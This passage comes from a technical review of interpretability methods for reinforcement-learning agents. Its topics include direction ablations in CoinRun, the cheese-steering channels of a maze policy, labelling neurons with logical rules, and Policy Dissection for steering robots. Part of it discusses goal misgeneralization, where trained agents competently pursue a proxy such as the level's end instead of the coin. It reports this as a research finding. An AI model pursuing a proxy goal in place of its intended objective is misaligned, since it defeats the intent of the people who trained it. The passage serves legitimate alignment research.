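
To test two of the other labels, the researchers edited the next layer's weights so that it no longer received anything along a chosen direction. They then ran each version of the agent on 10,000 levels and counted how often it failed.

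| Version | Failures from buzzsaws | From enemies moving left | From enemies moving right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% |
| Without the buzzsaw direction | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% |
| Without the left-moving enemy direction | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% |
| Original agent, invisible buzzsaws | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

The edits are highly specific. Failures from right-moving enemies also rose in the third row, but this may only be because enemies can turn round. The buzzsaw label is incomplete, though. In the last row, removing the direction caused only about 39% as many extra buzzsaw failures as making buzzsaws invisible, so the network must have other ways to detect them.

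The same test would have been almost useless for the coin, because an agent that could not see coins but kept running right would still reach the coin at the end of the level.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues tested whether agents trained with the coin at the far right had learned to seek the coin or the end of the level. They put the coin at a random reachable place in the test levels. The agents still avoided obstacles competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The researchers call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that the agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue something other than what training rewarded. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

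Hilton and colleagues' agent also ignored coins that were out of place. In levels where the coin had been moved, it generally no longer raised the value function. The reason is unclear because the test levels came from a slightly different version of the game, without the painted speed squares, and the directions were recalculated on those levels. The coin direction may have responded less to the coins, mattered less to the value function, or dropped out of the short list of directions.

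An agent's value function and policy can also learn different things. Langosco and colleagues found that the policy had learned to move right, while the value function had learned to give higher values to a location. The network does not use its value estimate to choose actions, so the two can differ without affecting what the agent does. A direction that raises the value estimate when a coin appears is therefore weak evidence that the agent's goal is to get coins. In this case, "coin" was a reasonable label for something the network perceived but the wrong label for a goal.

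Hilton and colleagues proposed a diversity hypothesis: features people can interpret tend to arise only where the training examples vary enough. They trained agents on different numbers of levels, and two researchers judged whether each agent's features made sense. On average, the judges accepted about 20% of the features with 100 training levels and 84% with 100,000. Hilton and colleagues call these figures illustrative, since the judges could partly guess the number of levels. The hypothesis might have served as a warning here, because CoinRun varies the layout of its levels but always puts the coin at the end.

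Researchers can deliberately build variation into an agent's training. An agent in one of Langosco and colleagues' mazes had learned to reach a yellow line. When offered a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem 89% of the time, so colour had mattered more than shape. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses mazes in which the goal has one of three colours and one of four shapes, sometimes alongside a second object that brings no reward, so the researchers can decide which features occur together in training.

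### The cheese channels

Langosco and colleagues also trained 15 versions of the mouse from the opening example. In version n, the cheese was always somewhere in the top right n-by-n block of squares in the maze. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied version 5, a network with 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers. Its input is a small colour image of the whole maze.

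When the cheese can be anywhere, the mouse sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the top right corner. Mini and colleagues looked at 5,239 mazes in which the two routes diverge at some junction, and the mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. They could predict with 82.4% accuracy whether it would reach the cheese, using three distances. The straight-line distance from the junction to the cheese helped the prediction even after they accounted for the walking distance. This is odd, because the mouse has to walk to the cheese to get its reward, and it suggests that the mouse is drawn to cheese that looks close.

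A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each with a 16-by-16 map. Looking through these maps by eye, the researchers found 11 channels with high values at the cheese's position. When they moved the cheese, the high values moved with it. Channel 55 was one of the clearest examples.

They then tested whether the cheese's position is the only information in these channels that affects the mouse's moves. They ran the network on one maze, replaced the values of the 11 channels with those from a run on a second maze, and let the network finish its calculation. If only the cheese's position matters, swapping in values from a maze with the cheese in the same place should change nothing, however different the walls are. Over 200 mazes, the swap changed the mouse's most likely move at the junction in 11% of cases when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes and in 40% when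 it was not.

A second measurement, over 30 mazes, covers every open square instead of only the junctions and includes a control group of channels.

| Channels swapped | Average change in action probabilities, cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| The 11 cheese channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 other channels chosen at random | 0.60% | 0.54% |

Only the cheese channels have a larger effect when the cheese's position differs, which supports the label. But 70% of their effect remains when the position is the same, so by this measure they carry a lot of information besides the cheese's position. Mini and colleagues say the result is weaker than they expected. They suggest that they may have picked channels with an unusually large influence on the mouse's actions, and that an average over all squares can hide large changes at a few important ones.

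The best-known experiment changes a single number. The researchers set one of the 256 values in channel 55 to +5.5, higher than the channel's normal value at the cheese, and left the layer's other 32,767 values alone. The mouse often went to the part of the maze that corresponds to the changed value, ignoring the real cheese. To measure how well this works, they took the shortest path from the start to the target square and calculated the geometric mean of the probabilities of its steps:

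$$P_{\mathrm{path}}(s_t) = \sqrt[t]{\prod_{i=0}^{t-1} \pi(a_i \mid s_i)}$$

Here π(a_i | s_i) is the probability that the mouse takes the correct step a_i at square s_i, and t is the number of steps. In 13-by-13 mazes without cheese, the average over all target squares was 0.647 when they changed channel 55 alone and 0.695 when they set one value in each of the 11 channels to +1.0.

These figures are probabilities per step, not arrival rates. A mouse that took each step correctly with probability 0.647 would complete a ten-step path without a mistake only about 1% of the time, though it could still correct its mistakes and arrive. One of the researchers informally estimated that changing 11 values would get the mouse to the top left of a large maze about half the time and to the bottom right about 14% of the time.

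The mouse starts at the bottom left, and steering it gets harder the farther the target is from its usual path to the top right corner. When the researchers swapped in values from mazes with cheese at the bottom right, the mouse usually still went to the top right. Steering also works less well in larger mazes. On average, though, it raised the path probability at every distance from the usual path. Real cheese at the target attracted the mouse more strongly than any of these edits did, so other parts of the network must also carry the cheese's position.

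Some channels near the end of the network correspond to directions of travel. Channel 73 shows how to tell whether a channel stands for an action or a condition on the state. In mazes where the mouse was at a junction, the channel was highly active and the cheese was in its usual corner, the path to the cheese led right 98% of the time, and the mouse went right 98% of the time. When the cheese was elsewhere, the path led right only 33% of the time, but the mouse still went right 98% of the time. "Go right" is therefore a better label than "the cheese is to the right", although both would have scored equally well in training. Channel 121 similarly corresponds to "go up". Setting it to zero in 1,000 mazes with the cheese at the bottom right, where going up is seldom useful, raised the share in which the mouse found the cheese from 40% to 52%.

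### A goal or a belief

Mini and colleagues describe the 11 channels as representing a goal. Their argument has three premises: the channels track the cheese's location, changing them redirects the mouse, and anything that meets both conditions represents a goal. The experiments support the first two premises, with the reservations above, but the third is in dispute.

In an online discussion, a reader asked why channel 55 should count as part of the mouse's motivation when it might only encode a belief about where the cheese is. A belief-like state tracks what is probably true of the world, while a desire-like one tracks what is valuable to the agent. Both affect behavior: a person who wants cheese and comes to believe it is in the kitchen will go to the kitchen. A belief about the cheese's position would change when the cheese moved, and altering that belief would redirect the mouse, so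 the first two premises can't distinguish a belief from a goal.

One of the researchers replied that by "cheese-seeking motivation" they meant any part of the calculation that draws the mouse towards a place, provided that place moves with the cheese when cheese is present. On this view, a motivation must consist of simpler operations that are not themselves motivations, and detecting where the cheese is can be one of them. Another researcher added that the channels seem to feed into different calculations, each of which makes the mouse more likely to pursue cheese under slightly different conditions.

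The reader accepted that motivations consist of simpler operations but doubted that changing beliefs would reliably control a more capable agent. When plans are complicated, there may be no dependable link between an agent's beliefs and a broad type of behaviour such as "pet all the cats". The researcher agreed and said the work was more about how learned motivations are structured than about control.

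The first reply justifies the word "motivation" by defining it broadly enough to include beliefs that guide action. That definition is legitimate, but it makes finding a "goal representation" less of a discovery than it sounds. The point about different conditions is more substantial because it is a claim about the network that experiments could confirm. Still, one belief can be used in several calculations.

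The researchers' other experiments mostly favour the belief reading. They calculated a "cheese vector", the difference between the layer's activity with the cheese in the maze and without it. Subtracting this vector lowered the median probability of stepping towards the cheese at the junction from 0.81 to 0.03, and in most mazes the mouse behaved as if the cheese were hidden. Adding the vector had almost no effect, though it should have made the mouse keener if the vector stood for a desire for cheese. A vector from one maze also worked in another only if the cheese there was within about two squares of the original position, as expected of information about a place. The mouse sometimes ignores the +5.5 value, just as it sometimes ignores real cheese. This suggests that the channels indicate where the cheese is and that later layers determine whether the mouse goes there.

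The dispute is hard to settle in this network because cheese was the only thing that brought a reward. Whatever makes the mouse value cheese never had to change, so it may be in the fixed weights rather than in any unit's activity. This is the same problem as in CoinRun, because the belief "the cheese is there" and the goal "go there" occurred together throughout training.

An experiment to test whether a cheese channel carries a belief or a goal would need mazes in which the cheese is sometimes bad. A coloured border could signal whether touching the cheese brings a reward or a penalty, with a second rewarded object always in the maze. After training, researchers would set a cheese channel to a high value at an empty square on the mouse's route. The mouse should approach that square in both cases if the channel carries a goal, but only when cheese is good if it carries a belief, and avoid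 it when cheese is bad. A simpler test, which needs no retraining, would check whether channel 55 is just as active at the cheese in mazes where the mouse goes to the corner. If it is, the channel doesn't represent what the mouse is currently pursuing.

A goal label should also add information beyond what is in the observation. *Searching for Goals* describes an agent with about 5 million parameters that plays Craftax, a two-dimensional survival game similar to Minecraft. Probes could predict the agent's likely current goal from its activity with high accuracy, but probes trained on the raw observation did just as well, since the surroundings and inventory often make it obvious what to do next. Steering the agent with the probes' directions did not make it pursue other goals, but changing its weights did. The researchers trained copies of the agent on new rewards, such as one for killing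 cows, and transferred the weights that changed most into the original. Transferring between 500 and 50,000 weights was enough for the original to match the retrained copies. At least in this agent, the goals it pursues seem to depend on weights that unit labels would not describe.

### An agent with several targets

Researchers have since looked for target units in an agent whose target changes during play. In the maze game Heist, the agent has to collect a blue, a green and a red key, in that order, to open locks on the way to a gem. The agent's network had five convolutional layers and trained for about 800 million steps.

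The researchers first tested whether different targets activated different channels by putting a different object at the end of the same corridor in each of four otherwise identical runs. In the last two convolutional layers, the same channels rose and fell together whatever the object was (average correlations of 0.96 and 0.93), and only their overall levels differed. The first layer had specialised channels, including five that each identified the blue key with over 90% accuracy. So this network apparently has no single unit for the target it is pursuing, although it has single units for some things it perceives.

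The researchers then tried to change the agent's target by changing the activation level. In a cross-shaped maze without locks and with one object in each arm, the agent went for the blue key 93% of the time. Adding 4.8 to every value in the last convolutional layer made it go for the green key 94% of the time. Subtracting 5.8 made it go for the red key 52% of the time, and the researchers do not fully understand why.

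The maps suggest how the agent chooses where to go. Some channels have strongly negative values in the parts of the maze where the agent still has something to collect, and these values rise towards zero as it collects each object. In one channel, the average rose from −12.6 at the start of an episode to −0.8 at the end. When the researchers set the values in three arms of the cross to zero, the agent went to the fourth arm every time, whichever objects the zeroed arms contained. Changing 13 of the layer's 32 channels was enough to produce this effect. Ordinary dissection would miss these negative values, as it would in diffusion models.

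Superposition could have hidden specialised directions among these shared channels. To check, the researchers trained five sparse autoencoders on each of the last two convolutional layers. Like the channels, a single feature could send the agent to different objects depending on its value, though most of the successful values were more extreme than 99.9% of those in normal play. This is evidence against a hidden set of features that each represent one target, but training a sparse autoencoder does little to encourage it to split a direction whose size determines which target it represents.

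The Heist results also bear on the dispute about the cheese channels. Adding the same number everywhere gives no information about location, so it can't have given the network a false belief about where the green key was. That makes it look more like a change of goal than the edit to channel 55 does. But the researchers' explanation is that the higher values resemble those from later in an episode, when the blue key has gone, so the network may be acting on a false belief about how far the game has progressed. Because the order of the keys never varied in training, "the blue key has gone" and "the green key is next" were always true together.

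## Labelling an agent's units with rules about its state

Many agents receive their state as a short list of numbers, such as a spacecraft's height, speed and tilt. A program can check at every moment of play whether those numbers meet a condition, so researchers don't need outlines or annotators. But a single condition, such as "height below 0.5", rarely matches what a unit responds to, so researchers combine several conditions into a rule, using a method from work on image classifiers.

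### Joining concepts with "and", "or" and "not"

*Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) extended Network Dissection from single concepts to logical formulas. For example, the formula "(water OR river) AND NOT blue" covers every pixel that shows water or a river and isn't blue. A formula's score for a unit is the IoU between the pixels the formula covers and the pixels where the unit is active.

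Mu and Andreas used beam search because there are far too many formulas to try. The search starts with the ten single concepts that best match the unit. It joins each of them to every concept in the dictionary, scores the results and keeps the best ten formulas. It repeats this step until the formulas reach a maximum length.

For the last convolutional layer of a scene classifier, the average IoU rose from 0.059 with single concepts to 0.099 with formulas of up to ten concepts. Unit 106's single-concept label was "bullring", which scored 0.05. Its longest formula lists pitches, courts and ball fields, excludes football fields, and scores 0.17, so the unit evidently responds to sports grounds in general. Mu and Andreas inspected 128 units and judged that 69% had learned a meaningful combination and 31% were polysemantic. Some of the meaningful formulas look arbitrary at first. For example,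 "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" describes a unit that responds to vertical rails, which the dictionary has no entry for.

A longer formula can raise the score without explaining the unit better, because each added concept gives the search another way to fit the sample. Beam search can also miss the best formula. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, developed an algorithm that always finds it. With overlapping concepts, beam search missed the best formula for 9% of units in one classifier and 39% in another. The loss in IoU was small. On the affected units of the first classifier, beam search's formulas scored 0.073, compared with 0.077 for the best formulas.

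A worse problem is that formulas can include conditions the data never test. One formula was "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room", which suggests that the unit ignores ball pits in dining rooms, but no image in the dataset showed one there. This problem is probably more common with agents, because an agent's own behaviour determines which combinations of conditions occur.

### Cutting an agent's state into concepts

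Jiang, Huang and Zuo's *Compositional Concept-Based Neuron-Level Interpretability for Deep Reinforcement Learning* is the closest adaptation of dissection to agents. One of their agents plays *Lunar Lander*, a simple video game in which it has to land a spacecraft on a pad. Gymnasium's documentation for the game lists eight state variables: horizontal position, height, horizontal and vertical speed, tilt, rate of rotation, and whether each of the two legs is touching the ground. At each step, the agent fires the left, right or main engine, or does nothing. Its network estimates the total future reward for each action, and the agent takes the one with the highest estimate.

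The two leg variables are already yes-or-no concepts, but the other six are continuous, so the researchers had to cut them into intervals. In an earlier version of the paper they did this by hand, with six intervals for horizontal position and seven for height. In the latest version, they cut each variable where the agent's value estimate changes most. The standard measure for such cuts is variance reduction:

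$$\Delta = \mathrm{Var}(V) - \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{|S_k|}{|S|}\, \mathrm{Var}(V \mid s \in S_k)$$

V is the value estimate, S is the set of sampled states, and S_k contains the states in the k-th interval. Suppose the estimate is 20 in half of the states and 60 in the other half, so its variance is 400. If the low estimates all come from heights above a certain point and the high ones from heights below it, a cut at that point leaves no variation within either interval, and the reduction is 400. A cut that leaves the same mix of estimates in both intervals doesn't reduce the variance. Because extra intervals never lower the reduction, the researchers used the elbow rule, which stops adding intervals when the gain levels off, and arrived at four intervals.

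The cuts therefore reflect differences in the agent's value estimate, and nobody has to guess them. But value is a poor basis for placing cuts when the situation is symmetrical. Drifting slowly left is about as good or bad as drifting slowly right, so the value estimate gives no reason to cut at zero, even though the direction of drift determines which engine to fire. One of the resulting intervals for horizontal speed runs from −0.34 to 0.48, which puts both directions into one concept. The hand-made intervals for horizontal position did have a boundary at zero.

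The researchers then sampled 10,000 states, counted a neuron as active if its value was above zero, and dropped neurons active in 5% of the states or fewer. For each remaining neuron in the 64-neuron second hidden layer, they ran a beam search of width 10 over formulas of up to five concepts. The score is Jaccard similarity, which is IoU computed over states instead of pixels. Beam search may not be necessary here, because four intervals for each of six variables, plus the two leg contacts, make only 26 concepts. Adding concepts one at a time gives about 650 million formulas, few enough for a computer to check them all.

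### Neurons of a lander and a card player

Neuron 19 in the lander's network matches "both legs down" with a score of 0.984. The label is convincing because the legs are off the ground for most of the descent, so a neuron unrelated to them could hardly score so well. But the match is a modest finding, since the network receives both leg contacts as inputs and only has to combine them.

The earlier version of the paper gave neuron 19 a different rule, "left leg or right leg down". If both versions describe the same trained network, as the recurring neuron numbers suggest, the recordings barely distinguish the two rules, because the rules differ only while exactly one leg is touching the ground, which seldom lasts long. Recording the neuron with the lander placed on one leg would show which rule fits.

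Neuron 41 scores even higher, at 0.999, but its label is less informative. Its rule includes a wide interval of horizontal speed, from −0.34 to 0.48. By Gymnasium's scale factors, a lander moving at 0.48 would travel from the pad to the edge of the screen in about four seconds. A controlled descent will mostly be slower, so the condition excludes little, and neuron 41 may respond to little more than the lander being airborne. In the earlier version, its rule was "nearly upright and left leg not down", which the researchers interpreted as control of the lander's attitude. A competent lander is nearly always upright in the air, so that rule is also close to "airborne".

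A third neuron, number 9, scores 0.840. The meaning of rules that involve height depends on cut points that the paper reports inconsistently. The highest interval, Y4, is above 0.91 in the text but above 1.37 in the table. The lander starts at about 1.4, so Y4 covers either the upper third of the descent or only its first moments.

Another agent plays blackjack. According to Gymnasium's *Blackjack*, the player sees the sum of their own cards, one of the dealer's cards, and whether they hold an ace that can count as 11. The player can "hit" (take another card) or "stick" (stop), and loses at once if the sum exceeds 21. Every sum and every dealer's card can be its own concept, so these variables don't have to be cut into ranges. Neuron 28 matches hands of 17 to 21 with a score of 0.92. Its activity raises the agent's estimate for sticking (weight 0.371) more than for hitting (weight 0.157),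 which agrees with standard advice for such hands.

### How high a score can be without a real match

Suppose a neuron is active in a share p of the states, a rule is true in a share q, and the two are independent. Their expected Jaccard similarity is then

$$J_0 = \frac{pq}{p + q - pq}$$

If p and q are both 95%, the expected overlap by chance is 90.25% of states and the union is 99.75%, which gives an IoU of 0.90. If both are 1%, the IoU expected by chance is 0.005. An IoU of 0.1 can therefore be respectable in Network Dissection, which counts only the top 0.5% of a unit's values as active (1% in the 2020 version), while 0.9 can be uninformative for a neuron that counts as active whenever its value is above zero.

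The search makes this worse because it can choose a rule that is nearly always true. When a variable has four intervals, joining all four with "or" gives a formula that holds in every state and is within the length limit. Its score equals the share of states in which the neuron is active, so a neuron that is active 95% of the time can get 0.95 from a rule that doesn't distinguish between states. The 5% filter removes neurons that are rarely active, which have low chance scores anyway, but keeps those that are almost always active.

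The rules of blackjack are enough to work out how common each concept is. Gymnasium draws cards from an infinite deck, so the 169 ordered pairs of card ranks are equally likely as opening hands. A neuron active in every state would have a score equal to the share of states in which the concept is true.

| Neuron | Rule | Reported score | Score of an always-active neuron on opening hands |
|---|---|---|---|
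| 28 | Player has 17 to 21 | 0.92 | 0.35 |
| 13 | Player has 6 to 10 | 0.79 | 0.15 |
| 17 | Dealer shows 7 to 10 | 0.89 | 0.54 |
| 6 | Player does not have 9, 10 or 11 | 0.89 | 0.88 |

The sampled states also include later hands, so the last column is only approximate. Even so, neurons 28, 13 and 17 clearly match their rules, while neuron 6 does no better than a neuron that never switches off. Neuron 6's label might still be right, since 9, 10 and 11 are good hands to hit on and the neuron lowers the estimate for hitting. The researchers could check this by comparing the moments when the neuron is inactive with the hands of 9, 10 or 11. This comparison involves a rare event and would have a low chance score.

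The same problem arose in the original work. Mu and Andreas also labelled units in a model that judges whether one sentence follows from another, and again counted a unit as active when its activation was above zero. The best rule for one unit was that the first sentence contains a noun and the second doesn't contain "sleeping", "alone" or "nobody", which is true of nearly every pair of sentences. Mu and Andreas marked this unit as "unclear", even though its rule scored 0.586 and the sensible rules for three other units scored only 0.118 to 0.239.

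La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, showed that weak activity can be misleading. They split each unit's non-zero values into five ranges and looked for the best formula for each. The average IoU was 0.27 for the lowest range and only 0.09 for the highest, but the formulas for the lowest range were mostly of the type "black OR blue OR grey", which the method also returns for untrained networks. In a network whose units can't go below zero, the lowest range got a formula of this type for 93% of the units tested. A threshold at zero groups these weak values with the strong ones.

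Chance scores also make it harder to interpret the lander paper's finding that neurons match rules less well as layers get wider. A wide layer may spread each concept over more neurons, so that each one matches it less well. But if neurons in wide layers are active less often, their scores would fall even if the match were just as good. Reporting how often the neurons are active at each width would help separate the two explanations.

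### Changing the state instead of the neuron

To test their labels, Jiang and colleagues changed the state so that a neuron's rule no longer held. With a hand of 20 against a dealer's 9, neuron 28's value is 2.04 and the agent sticks. With a hand of 14, its value is −1.03 and the agent hits. In the lander, they moved the craft from the right of the pad (0.27) to the left (−0.24). Neuron 5 fell from 4.00 to −4.48, and the agent switched from the left engine to the main engine.

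This is good evidence about what the neurons respond to, because only one variable changed each time. It doesn't show that the agent's choice depends on these neurons, although the researchers suggest it does when they say their method captures the network's decision-making logic. Any competent player sticks on 20 and hits on 14, and changing the hand affects the whole network, so the agent might have made the same choices with neuron 28 disconnected.

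If the reported weights connect neuron 28 directly to the two outputs, a value of 2.04 adds (0.371 − 0.157) × 2.04 ≈ 0.44 to the advantage of sticking, in a game where a win is worth 1. That is a large contribution, but the layer's other 63 neurons also contribute, and we can't tell whether the agent would still stick without neuron 28 unless we know their total. Setting neuron 28 to zero while leaving the hand at 20 would test this directly.

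The lander test is also too lenient. The earlier version, which gives neuron 5's rule in full, includes the condition that the horizontal position is *not* between −0.25 and 0. At −0.24 the rule is false, as the test requires. But at −0.30, with everything else unchanged, it is true again, so moving the lander slightly further left should switch the neuron back on. That would be strange behaviour for a neuron that helps to correct the lander's position. It seems more likely that the search fitted the rule to the states in the sample. Running the network once more, at −0.30, would have shown which is the case.

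Mu and Andreas had used a similar test on classifiers, adding words or image patches chosen to activate particular neurons and checking whether the classifier's answer changed. The survey *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) criticizes them for not validating their explanations. That seems harsh, since changing the answer this way does support a neuron's label, although an inserted word also affects other neurons.

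### A decision tree for each neuron

In *Measuring Interpretability of Neural Policies of Robots with Disentangled Representation*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2022) trained a decision tree for each neuron to predict its value from the state, without using the threshold at zero or the intervals. A decision tree applies a series of tests, such as whether the speed is below some number, and each result determines the next test. The conditions that lead to a prediction, joined by "and", form a rule. Training chooses the cut points to fit that neuron.

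This largely avoids the problem of neurons that are always active, because the tree describes how a neuron's value varies and has nothing to predict if the value never changes. Wang and colleagues also trained a classifier to infer the most likely rule from the neuron's value, because a robot outside the simulator may not have access to its exact state.

One of their robots was a simulated two-legged runner. The tree for neuron 7 used the position of the back thigh and the speed of the front shin to distinguish when the runner was on the ground from when it was in the air, and the neuron's activity rose and fell with each stride. Neuron 3 peaked when a foot touched down too early or the runner flipped forwards, so Wang and colleagues suggest monitoring such neurons to detect failures. Rules about the state can also label a network that never receives the state directly. In a driving task,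 the network received camera images, but the trees used the car's heading and its distance from the centre of the lane.

To compare network designs, the researchers measured how clearly each rule belongs to one neuron. They used the mutual information gap, corrected for overlapping rules. This is the information that the best neuron carries about a rule minus the information that the second-best neuron carries, divided by the total uncertainty about the rule. For the runner, a compact design called a neural circuit policy had a gap of 0.22, compared with 0.15 to 0.19 for five other designs. It also needed about four rules per neuron instead of six. Both measures come from the same trees, so the two results are not fully independent.

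Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their rules cover only a single time step and state variables that a person has selected. Like a formula, a tree describes a correlation, and Wang and colleagues did not switch the neurons off to see whether the runner stumbled.

### Facts from a simulator

In *What do navigation agents learn about their environment?*, Dwivedi, Roig and colleagues (2022) removed the units they had labelled. Their agents move through simulated rooms, and the simulator has information that the agents don't receive, such as whether the target object is visible and which places the agent can reach. One agent had to find a named object. Its network has 512 recurrent units, which act as a memory because their values carry over from one step to the next.

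To ensure that the agents visited enough kinds of state, the researchers made every agent follow routes that people had steered, including deliberate collisions and repeated visits. For each fact, they trained a set of decision trees to predict it from all 512 units at once. They calculated each unit's Shapley value, which is the average change in the prediction when the unit is added to a group of other units. Unit 10 ranked highly for predicting that the target was visible, and unit 402 for predicting that an obstacle was ahead.

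A Shapley value measures how much the trees rely on a unit, so Dwivedi and colleagues tested the agent's own reliance by fixing groups of units at their average values. Fixing the top 10 units for target visibility greatly reduced the agent's efficiency, a measure that combines success with route length. Fixing 50 random units had little effect, so the agent relies on something in those 10 units, though this doesn't show what unit 10 does on its own. Fixing the obstacle units reduced efficiency less and raised the success rate, perhaps because the agent explored more.

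An ablation can seem to confirm the wrong label, as it did for a second agent, which had to reach a given point. The trees could predict how far this agent had moved from its starting place, and fixing the 50 units that mattered most for that prediction brought its success rate almost to zero. This is weak evidence that the agent needs to keep track of its starting place, because six of the 50 were also among the top units for the distance to the target, and fixing only those six also caused a drastic drop. Many of the highest-ranked units for distance from the start also barely changed in value during an episode.

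The researchers also ran the analysis on untrained networks. For the object-finding agent, only the better of two trained networks predicted reachable places well, so training had made a difference. For the point-reaching agent, untrained networks predicted them too. A fact that can be read from an untrained network may already be present in its inputs, so finding it in a trained network is weak evidence of what the agent has learned.

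### Sparse features in an agent that guesses rules

Tan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders*, matched sparse features instead of single neurons. Their agent sorts circles, stars, squares and triangles into four buckets. One of two hidden rules determines which bucket accepts each shape, and no shape has the same bucket under both rules. The agent learns only whether each move was accepted, so it has to guess at first. If its first move is rejected, the agent can switch to the other rule.

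Tan and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on the agent's internal activity and compared its features with eight concepts, the four shapes and the four buckets that the agent could choose. Instead of Jaccard similarity, they used precision and recall:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{|A_j \cap L_c|}{|A_j|}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|A_G \cap L_c|}{|L_c|}$$

Here A_j is the set of moments when feature j is active, and L_c is the set of moments when concept c is present. A feature's precision for c is the share of its active moments in which c is present. G is the group of features whose precision for c is at least a chosen threshold τ, and A_G is the set of moments when any feature in G is active. Recall is the share of moments in L_c that are also in A_G.

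With τ at 0.8, the feature groups for buckets had a recall of 1.00 but a precision of only 0.51, even though each feature had reached 0.8 individually. A group counts as active whenever any of its features is, and the features mostly agree when they are right but make different mistakes, so the false alarms add up. Recall alone would hide them, because a group that was always active would also have perfect recall. Its precision would be 0.25 if the agent used all four buckets equally often. For shapes, recall was 0.79 and precision 0.72.

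These concepts describe the agent's moves more than its state. The researchers also trained the autoencoder to predict the agent's preferences among actions, which encourages it to find features for shapes and buckets. Some features are more specific, such as one that is active at the start of an episode when the agent puts a circle in bucket 1, a move that succeeds about half the time. Tan and colleagues connect this feature with trying out one of the two rules, but it may only represent a habitual opening move. They did not change the feature's value during play. If suppressing it made the agent start with the other rule and apply that rule to every shape, "trying out a rule" would be the better label.

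## Labelling an agent's units by the movements they drive

A rule such as "both legs down" describes the states in which a unit is active. When an agent has a body, researchers can instead label a unit by how the body moves, then set the unit to a chosen value and check whether the body moves that way. In *Human-AI Shared Control via Policy Dissection*, Li, Peng and colleagues (2022) did this for simulated cars and legged robots trained with reinforcement learning. Other researchers have since tried related methods on much larger robot policies, which learn by imitating demonstrations and take camera images and written instructions as input.

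### Finding a unit with the same rhythm

The idea for Policy Dissection comes from neuroscience. When neuroscientists electrically stimulate different areas of a primate's motor cortex, the part of the brain that controls movement, the animal makes different meaningful movements. These results map places in the cortex to movements, and Li and colleagues wanted a similar map for a policy network.

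The labelling procedure first runs the trained agent for five episodes without interfering. At every time step, it records the output of every unit and every measure of motion being studied, such as speed, height and yaw (the direction the body faces).

They then compare the rhythms of these recordings, because a walking body repeats some movements quickly and others slowly. A short-time Fourier transform cuts each recording into overlapping windows of 64 time steps and measures how strong each frequency is in each window. The squared strengths form a spectrogram, SG. For a unit's recording z and a quantity of motion s, the frequency discrepancy is

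$$\mathrm{Dis}(z, s) = \sum_{d} \sum_{\omega} \lVert \mathrm{SG}(d, \omega \mid z) - \mathrm{SG}(d, \omega \mid s) \rVert^2$$

where d is the window and ω the frequency. For each quantity, the researchers pick the unit with the lowest average discrepancy over the five episodes and call it a motor primitive. The formula compares absolute strengths, so unless the recordings are first put on a common scale, the choice of unit could depend on whether speed is in metres per second or kilometres per hour.

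A spectrogram doesn't show where in its cycle a signal is. A unit that peaks when the robot is fastest can have the same spectrogram as one that peaks when it is slowest. To find the sign, Li and colleagues take the phase Φ of both recordings at the dominant frequency, average the difference over D windows and N episodes, and convert it to a number between −1 and 1:

$$p = \frac{1}{DN} \sum_{d} \sum_{n} \big[\Phi(z) - \Phi(s)\big], \qquad \rho = 1 - \frac{2|p|}{\pi}, \qquad v = c\,\rho$$

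If the unit and the quantity rise and fall together, p is 0 and ρ is 1, and if they are half a cycle apart, p is π and ρ is −1. The researchers then force the unit to the value v to increase the quantity, or to −v to reduce it. They set the strength c separately from the recordings, usually by trying several values and in one experiment by using an automatic controller to adjust it.

Some behaviours need several units at once. Cassie, a two-legged robot, had learned only to move forward, but it did a backflip when the researchers forced the units for height, pitch and knee force together. They had to set a stopping time by hand because the robot would otherwise have kept flipping. They also note that the two knees may push unequally and make the robot roll, and that correcting this takes another unit.

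### People at the controls

To measure how useful the units are, Li and colleagues gave people a keyboard on which each key forced the units for one behaviour, such as braking or changing lane. Five licensed drivers took part in each experiment. The driving agents had trained on 50 maps with about two other cars each and no obstacles. The 20 test maps had about six cars each, plus traffic cones and broken-down vehicles. The table covers agents trained with two standard reinforcement-learning algorithms, PPO and SAC. Cost is the number of time steps in which the car is in a collision.

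| Who drives | Success rate | Cost per episode | Steps with human input |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO agent alone | 0.75 | 3.37 | none |
| PPO agent, person presses unit keys | 0.95 | 0.05 | 2.55 |
| PPO agent, person takes over steering and pedals when needed | 0.92 | 0.32 | 30.58 |
| SAC agent alone | 0.75 | 5.75 | none |
| SAC agent, person presses unit keys | 0.95 | 0.80 | 2.85 |
| SAC agent, person takes over steering and pedals when needed | 0.90 | 0.42 | 26.52 |
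| Person drives the whole way | 0.95 | 0.47 | 405.57 |

With the keys, both agents succeed as often as a person who drives the whole way, and the PPO agent has fewer collisions. But the last column makes the keys look better than they are, because it counts every step of a manual takeover but only the key press that starts an intervention. The unit then stays forced until the person presses another key or a preset time runs out, and someone has to watch the road throughout with either method.

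A four-legged robot had learned to cross bumpy ground using only its joint angles, joint torques and orientation, so it could not detect obstacles. In a simulated forest it covered a distance of 6.55 by itself and 16.94 when a person used the keys to turn and stop it. A robot trained in the forest with a depth camera covered 18.64. Some participants found the robot harder to manage than the car, because stopping it on a downward slope could make it roll or flip forwards.

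Li and colleagues also tested precision with a robot that had learned to follow turning commands. They set the command to zero and let an automatic controller adjust the yaw unit instead. The robot held its heading about as precisely as with ordinary commands but responded slightly more slowly to a new target. This is an easy case because a network that has learned to turn on command must carry the command from its inputs to its outputs.

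### Accelerators and speedometers

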